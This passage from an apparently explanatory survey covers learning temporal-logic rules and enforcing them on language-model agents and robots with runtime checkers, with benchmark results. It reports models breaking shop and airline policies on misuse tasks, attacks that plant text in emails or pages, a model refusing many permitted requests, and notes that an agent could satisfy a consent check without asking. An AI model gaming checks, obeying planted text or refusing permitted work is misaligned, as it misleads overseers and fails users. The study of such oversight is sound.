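*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) applies this idea to the pollinating robot and its four possible outcomes. The user sees two sequences of events and can prefer one, call them equally good or say they can't be compared. A reward model like Christiano and colleagues' can't represent the third answer, because it gives every run a number. Rahmani and Fu's program instead learns a finite-state machine that assigns each sequence to a rank, along with a partial order of the ranks. In effect, it learns both the temporal goals and the preferences between them.

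The program first groups the sequences the user considers equally good. It then builds a tree with a path for each sequence and tries to merge the tree's states. It rejects any merge that would make sequences from different groups end in the same state. For example, "tulip" and "tulip, daisy" must end in different states, because the user prefers the second.

Finding the smallest machine that fits an arbitrary set of comparisons is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. But Rahmani and Fu prove that their program finds exactly the right machine in polynomial time if the comparisons are "characteristic". Roughly, this means that the sequences exercise every transition of the true machine, and that the comparisons separate every pair of states that differ and determine the order of the ranks.

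The table shows how many of ten random samples led to the right machine for the garden.

| Sequences in the sample | Each compared with a third of the others | Each compared with half of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

With 200 sequences, comparing each with half of the others takes at least 10,000 comparisons, over ten times as many as Christiano and colleagues needed to teach backflips. That is too many questions about three kinds of flower to expect a person to answer. In the experiments, a program generated the answers from the true machine and made no mistakes. A person who accidentally called two sequences equally good even once could merge two ranks that should be separate, and the method can't discount such an error as a reward model can.

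### Rules proposed by a language model

A language model can propose rules without searching through every possible formula, because it already knows a lot about tools, kitchens and shops. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, use one model to choose an agent's actions and a second to review completed runs. The reviewer looks for mistakes and wasted effort, and proposes rules of the form

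G(condition → X(action)) or G(condition → X ¬(action)).

The condition must have occurred in a run that the reviewer has seen. A separate program then checks each action against the rules, and the first model has to choose again if its action breaks one.

On 100 simulated household tasks, the rules raised the completion rate from 47% to 72%. The reviewer worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds, so some of the improvement may come from extra attempts. In the video game Minecraft, the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%. The average number of actions needed to obtain a diamond fell from 45.5 to 35.8, but this average comes from only five runs with each version.

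The learned Minecraft rules mix three kinds of statement:

- "Don't mine iron ore without a stone or iron pickaxe" describes what the game permits.
- "If you have logs but no planks, craft planks" is a step in a recipe.
- "Don't explore if iron and coal are nearby" is advice about saving time.

All three have the same logical form, so a person who received only the list of formulas couldn't tell which kind each one is, such as whether it is a requirement or a tip. Gokhale and colleagues do distinguish safety rules, which experts write, from performance rules, which the reviewer learns, but the formulas themselves don't show this distinction.

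The difference matters when the agent has a reason to break the rule. LogicGuard deletes a rule that blocks the agent too often, so that bad advice doesn't leave it stuck. That makes sense for a tip about exploring, but if the ward rule were treated the same way, a robot that repeatedly tried to skip disinfection would get the rule deleted.

Learned rules can also include coincidences. One learned formula lets the agent equip its iron pickaxe only if it has fewer than two sticks. Sticks have no bearing on equipping a pickaxe, and the accompanying explanation doesn't mention them. Crafting the pickaxe uses up two sticks, so the agent had probably run out of them in the runs that the reviewer saw.

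### Testing proposed rules on old runs

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a test that each rule must pass before it takes effect. A language model fills in one of six templates, such as "do this before that" or "don't repeat an action that changed nothing", rather than writing formulas freely. An ordinary program then turns the completed template into a check on the agent's actions, and the system replays recorded runs to see what the rule would have blocked. To pass, a rule must block something in at least 30% of the failed runs while blocking few useful actions, especially in successful runs. If a rule fails, the model receives the actions that the rule wrongly blocked and tries again, for up to three rounds.

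The model needed successful runs as well as failed ones. In an early trial on WebShop, a simulated online shop, it had only failed runs to work from, and its rule wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful runs. The rule described what the agent usually did, whether the run succeeded or failed. The replay test also helped. On runs the system had not used before, the rate of harmful blocking was 6.5% for rules that passed the test and 23.1% for rules that failed it.

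In ScienceWorld, a text game about school experiments, an agent can lose immediately by selecting the object it is testing before the thermometer. With the learned rules in force, the share of games with a violation fell from 70% to 0%, and in WebShop it fell from 40% to 1%. Zhao and colleagues counted violations with the same rules that blocked them, so figures near zero are expected. The average scores, which aren't measured with those rules, rose by 10.1 and 8.0 points.

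The method found acceptable rules for only 10 of ScienceWorld's 30 types of task. On those ten, rules written by people scored about five points higher on average, though the difference was uncertain. The learned rules also varied between attempts. In three attempts with the same evidence, the model chose the same templates for only 2 of 20 types of task. The resulting rules still agreed on 86% of individual decisions, so many of the differences had no effect.

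A larger problem with learning an expert's norms is that MetaAct learns what separates high-scoring runs from low-scoring ones. Suppose a hospital run counts as successful if the sample reaches the lab. Robots that skip disinfection arrive sooner, so many successful runs would break the ward rule. If the model generated that rule, the replay test could reject it for blocking useful actions. MetaAct can find such a norm only if someone has already marked the violations as failures.

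Other methods have the opposite problem of mistaking a habit for a requirement. Roy and colleagues' program inferred from simulated drone flights that a change in heading always comes with a change in sideways tilt. Aircraft normally tilt when they turn, but a monitor that enforced this pattern would report a violation whenever the drone turned while level, even if its operator had no objection.

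### What a learned formula still offers

A learned formula still has some advantages over a learned reward. Its monitor keeps track of the past, and people can correct the formula. For example, anyone who knows Minecraft can delete the condition about sticks if they read the rules carefully enough to notice it.

A temporal logic constraint can't be traded off against other goals, which is a problem when a program infers the constraint wrongly. If it infers G ¬*in_B* because the nurse never had an errand in ward B, the robot will refuse to take an urgent sample there. A learned reward might contain the same mistake as a modest penalty, which a sufficiently important delivery would outweigh. Treating a rule as absolute makes sense when a hospital has decided on it, but much less sense when a program has guessed it from a few runs.

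Learned formulas also lose most of the advantage that written norms have in situations nobody has demonstrated. To infer G ¬*stab*, for example, a program needs some evidence that stabbing was possible and that the expert avoided it.

Asking the expert can supply some of the missing information. In the example with three deliveries, a program could show the nurse two invented runs, one that enters ward B without disinfecting and one that disinfects first. The program would supply the candidate formulas and the questions, but the nurse would decide what counts as a rule, and the answers would settle which of the three formulas is right. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest a similar approach, in which the learner generates new environments and asks the demonstrator to act in them.

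None of this helps if the right formula isn't among the candidates, which can happen when the propositions are too crude. Crude propositions were the most common reason LogicGuard failed in the household tasks. When the task was to put four plates into four boxes, one in each, its propositions treated every plate and box as a separate object, so a formula for the goal had to cover 24 arrangements. Likewise, a reward model trained on video might learn from a nurse's choices how close is too close to a frail patient, but no program can infer a formula about that distance until somebody adds a proposition for "too close".

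## Whether constraints can be enforced on language-model agents

A company can enforce a rule it trusts without training a language-model agent to follow it, by putting a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker compares each proposed call with the record of earlier calls and blocks any that would break the rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such checker, called Agent-C.

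### Identifying the right customer

One of their examples is an online shop. Its policy requires the agent to confirm who a customer is, by email address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. Let *identify* be a successful customer lookup and *read_order* a call that reads an order's details. The ordering part of the rule is then

¬*read_order* W *identify*

After one lookup, this permits every order in the shop, so once Ana has identified herself, the agent may read Ben's orders too.

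LTL is propositional, meaning that it has no variables, so connecting orders with their owners takes a separate copy of the formula, ¬*read_o* W *identify_c*, for each order o and its owner c. A shop with 5,000 orders needs 5,000 formulas, plus another for each new order. If the engineers don't know in advance who owns what, they need a formula for every pair of customer and order:

¬(*read_o* ∧ *owns_c_o*) W *identify_c*

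With 1,000 customers, that makes five million formulas.

Agent-C avoids this by using first-order logic, which adds variables, "for every" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Leaving out some details, its rule is

∀t [ *read*(o) at t → ∃t′ < t ( *lookup* at t′ ∧ *result*(t′) = *owner*(o) ) ]

The example rule lets the agent read an order only if an earlier lookup returned that order's owner. Agent-C gets the owner from the shop's database just before the call that reads the order. If the only lookup returned Ana, the agent may read Ana's orders but not Ben's. The rule covers only lookups by email, so on its own it would block a customer who gave a name and postcode instead.

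A solver takes the recorded calls, the proposed call and the rules, and searches for a continuation of the run that satisfies every rule. If there is none, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the call and continue from there, but with commercial models it has to send the whole prompt again. The small open model Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of the shop tasks when Agent-C went back within the call and 36.5% when it resent the prompt.

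The shop's refund rule is simpler. Refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. This is an action constraint that depends on present conditions:

G(*refund* → (*same_method* ∨ *gift_card*))

The checker needs the database, because the original payment method may not appear in the record, but it doesn't need to store earlier calls. Agent-C's version of *gift_card* tests only whether the payment method's identifier contains the text "gift_card". A refund to somebody else's gift card would therefore pass unless the refund tool or another rule checks who owns the card.

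Other systems keep the formulas propositional and handle the data outside them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) evaluates conditions such as "the refund is at most $42" separately for each call and passes the results, true or false, to an ordinary monitor. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) makes separate copies of a rule as new names come up. In its travel example, checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't entitle the agent to book a trip from Toronto to Montreal. *MENTOR* uses a solver only for conditions on a call's arguments, such as who may fly business class.

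### Results in the shop and the airline

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. They also wrote 34 misuse tasks, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. With Agent-C, average conformance to the policy across all these tasks rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. They report that task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The table gives the results for the ordinary tasks.

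| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with it | Success without Agent-C | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

If we weight these rows by the number of tasks, the success rates are lower than the reported averages. Claude's rate rises from 66.1% to 69.3% and GPT-5's from 61.0% to 64.3%, so the gains are still about three points.

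Without Agent-C, Claude and GPT-5 both followed the policy about 86% of the time on ordinary tasks. The gap between their overall averages comes from the misuse tasks, where Claude without Agent-C followed the policy in only 24% of the shop tasks and 47% of the airline tasks, compared with 71% and 78% for GPT-5. With Agent-C, neither model completed any of the forbidden goals.

A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking the policy, so a checker can raise success by redirecting an agent that would have finished the task in a forbidden way. With Claude on the airline tasks, Agent-C raised conformance by 30 points but success by only 1.5, so most of the runs it made conformant apparently still failed.

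Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with two other guards. AgentSpec is a language for rules that are triggered by an event, test some conditions and then take an action, such as blocking the call. DynaGuard is a language model trained to judge whether behaviour follows a policy written in English. These are the results on ordinary tasks with the open model Qwen3-32B:

| Guard | Shop: conformance | Shop: success | Airline: conformance | Airline: success |
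|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |

DynaGuard improved conformance, but the agent completed fewer shop tasks with it than with no guard. AgentSpec had slightly higher success than Agent-C on the airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules, so AgentSpec's scores depend on those rules as well as on the language.

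### What 100% means

The 100% result follows from Agent-C's design. Agent-C releases a call only if the solver finds that the run can still satisfy the rules, and Kamath and colleagues prove that this keeps the record compliant. But the guarantee covers only the rules as written and the events that the system records. A refund to the wrong gift card would count as conforming if no rule forbade it.

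The record can also be wrong. Some actions require the customer's consent, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the model calls to record it. A model that called this tool without asking the customer would still satisfy the rule. The guarantee also assumes that no other process changes the database while the agent is working.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) sets out similar conditions for its checker, FORGE. FORGE has to intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, the facts it receives have to be accurate, and the policy has to express what the user intended.

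Checks on tool calls don't cover what the model writes to people. An agent that has properly read Ana's order can still give her the wrong delivery date. Xiao and colleagues found a similar gap when they replayed tests that plant text in emails or web pages to redirect an agent. Their rules cut the share of successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%. Across the 22 models they examined, 82% of the attacks that the rules missed involved no harmful tool call; for example, some only changed the agent's written answer.

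Strict rules can also stop useful work. In tests of the same kind, FORGE reduced the success rate of attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

### Newer models

FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a database query language. They can refer to past events but can't require a later action. Palumbo and colleagues tested three newer models on updated versions of the shop and airline tasks. The table shows task success.

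| Model | Airline, without FORGE | Airline, with FORGE | Shop, without FORGE | Shop, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |

The checker helped two of the models on the airline tasks and made little difference in the shop. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) offers an explanation. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failed airline tasks, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error. The shop's tools already reject many forbidden requests, so a second check adds little.

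Reddy and colleagues used only four checks, each a short program that reads the database before a change. Success on the airline tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 29.6% to 42.0% for GPT-4o mini. With GPT-4o mini, nearly all the improvement came from a single check on cancellations, which was right every time it blocked a call. Another check was right only 5% of the time, and a badly written deterministic check will repeat its mistake whenever the same case comes up.

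Anand and colleagues used a stricter measure, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all five of five attempts. On the airline tasks, their system, MENTOR, raised this from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. They also repeated the comparison with AgentSpec and DynaGuard. On a set of tasks about company operations, the open model Gemma 4 scored 51% with no guard, 28% with DynaGuard, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR.

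None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and stronger models may break fewer rules without a checker. A checker would then help less on average, but a company might still want one for rules where a single violation is serious.

### Rules for a robot

A checker can supervise a robot in the same way. Yang and colleagues tested their LTL module, the Safety Chip, on a robot whose actions were chosen by GPT-4. The module translates English rules into formulas, which an expert can verify, and combines them into one automaton. When the module blocks an action, a language model generates an explanation so the agent can choose again.

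The experiments used 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each, such as closing the fridge after opening it. They also included two tasks with up to ten rules for a real four-legged robot. A run counts as safe if the robot never breaks a rule.

| Agent | Simulation: success | Simulation: safe | Real robot: success | Real robot: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 94% | 30% | not tested | not tested |
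| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 98% | 34% |
| Safety Chip, unverified formulas | 88% | 94% | not tested | not tested |
| Safety Chip, verified formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The module enforced unverified formulas as strictly as verified ones, so mistranslated rules made the robot less safe and less successful. In another set of simulated tasks, about the order of visiting rooms, unverified formulas reduced safety to 84% and success to 76%. The perfect scores also rely on accurate detectors. In simulation, the module read the positions and states of objects directly from the simulator, and the tests on the real robot assumed no mechanical failures.

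Putting the rules in the prompt worked less well as the number of rules grew. On the real robot, the agent prompted this way was safe in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules and in none with more than five. Xiao and colleagues found a different failure when they tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on customer service procedures. With the rules in its prompt, the model refused most forbidden requests but also many permitted ones. Its success on permitted tasks fell from 87% with the fewest rules to 18% with ten or more. Their checker kept success at 77% or above however many rules there were.

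### Why a checker can't block a missed duty

A checker can block a forbidden refund because the call itself breaks the rule, but an agent can always put off a duty that has no deadline. Suppose the shop also wants a confirmation email after every refund, written G(*refund* → F *email*). No single call after the refund violates this rule, so the checker has nothing to block. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) therefore scores such rules after the run ends.

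The checker can at least refuse to let the agent finish. Xiao and colleagues' system lists the unfulfilled duties at the end of a session and asks the agent to carry them out. Anand and colleagues' system rejects the agent's "done" call while any duty is unfulfilled, until the agent reaches a call limit. But neither system can make the model carry out a duty, such as sending an email, and a customer may close the chat or a server may crash before the model does so.

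Agent-C's guarantee has the same limit. If the model stops before making a required follow-up call, Agent-C marks the run as ending in an error, and the theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end without an error. The follow-up rules can require the agent to make a later call, but they can't require the call to succeed, so an email that bounces still satisfies the rule.

A deadline makes the duty enforceable. With G(*refund* → X *email*), Xiao and colleagues' checker rejects any call immediately after a refund except the email. This is inconvenient if the agent first has to look up the customer's address. A longer deadline, such as five calls, would allow the lookup.

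### Permitted steps that lead nowhere

An agent can take only permitted steps and still reach a point where every option breaks a rule. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent must never email a customer who has opted out. For a single customer, the two rules are

- G(*refund* → F *email*)
- G(*opt_out* → G ¬*email*)

The customer opts out and then asks for a refund. Paying the refund breaks neither rule, but afterwards the agent can't send the email without breaking the second rule or finish without breaking the first.

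A checker that tests each rule separately lets this refund through. Xiao and colleagues' system checks rules this way, after first testing whether they can all hold together. These two rules can both hold in any run where nobody opts out, so that test wouldn't report a conflict. Agent-C's solver checks all the rules together, so it would find that no continuation satisfies both and block the refund. The customer then gets no money, which the shop probably didn't want either, but the refusal exposes the conflict before the agent has done anything irreversible.

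Checking that a compliant continuation exists still doesn't guarantee compliance, because the agent doesn't control what its tools return. Suppose an airline requires a ticket to follow every payment, and the agent charges the card before checking for seats. The checker allows the charge because a compliant continuation exists in which a seat is free. If the flight turns out to be full, no call can satisfy the rule. Lignos and colleagues' unrealizable instructions have the same problem, because some possible event makes them impossible to follow.

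Anand and colleagues convert the rules into a game in which the agent chooses each call and the environment chooses the result. Before the agent starts, a program marks the calls that break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. Engineers could use such a game for a stricter check, which requires that the agent can comply whatever its tools return. But if the booking tool might fail every time, no agent can guarantee a ticket, so this check would forbid the agent to take any payment. To avoid that, the engineers would have to assume that the tool eventually works.

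An agent's whole plan can also be checked before the agent carries it out. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, a system that converts the plan into a finite-state model and tests it against temporal rules. This can find a dead end several steps ahead, as long as the plan covers the results that the tools actually return.

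Yang and colleagues' module allows an action only if the automaton still has a path to an accepting state. The automaton represents the rules but not the building, so that path might require the robot to go through a locked door.

### After a call is blocked

Refusing a call doesn't tell the agent what to do instead. Anand and colleagues found that agents under the other guards often repeated a blocked call. MENTOR therefore quotes the rule and suggests a permitted call, such as checking the distance before booking a train. With open models, it can also adjust the probabilities of the next words to make a useful call more likely. This helped Llama 3.1, which sometimes failed to act on written advice.

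Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks that require calls in a set order, and compared two ways of responding to a violation. In the first, the checker blocks the call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. In the second, it ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule. They scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied.

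| Model | No intervention | Warning | Ending the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Warnings improved the scores of five of the seven models. Ending the run made DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 do worse than with no intervention, because they lost the chance to recover.

Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping an agent partway through a procedure can cause harm. If the checker stops an agent after it cancels a customer's old flight but before it books the new one, the customer has no flight. The airline may prefer to undo the cancellation or pass the case to a person, and it must decide how to respond for each procedure before the agent starts work.
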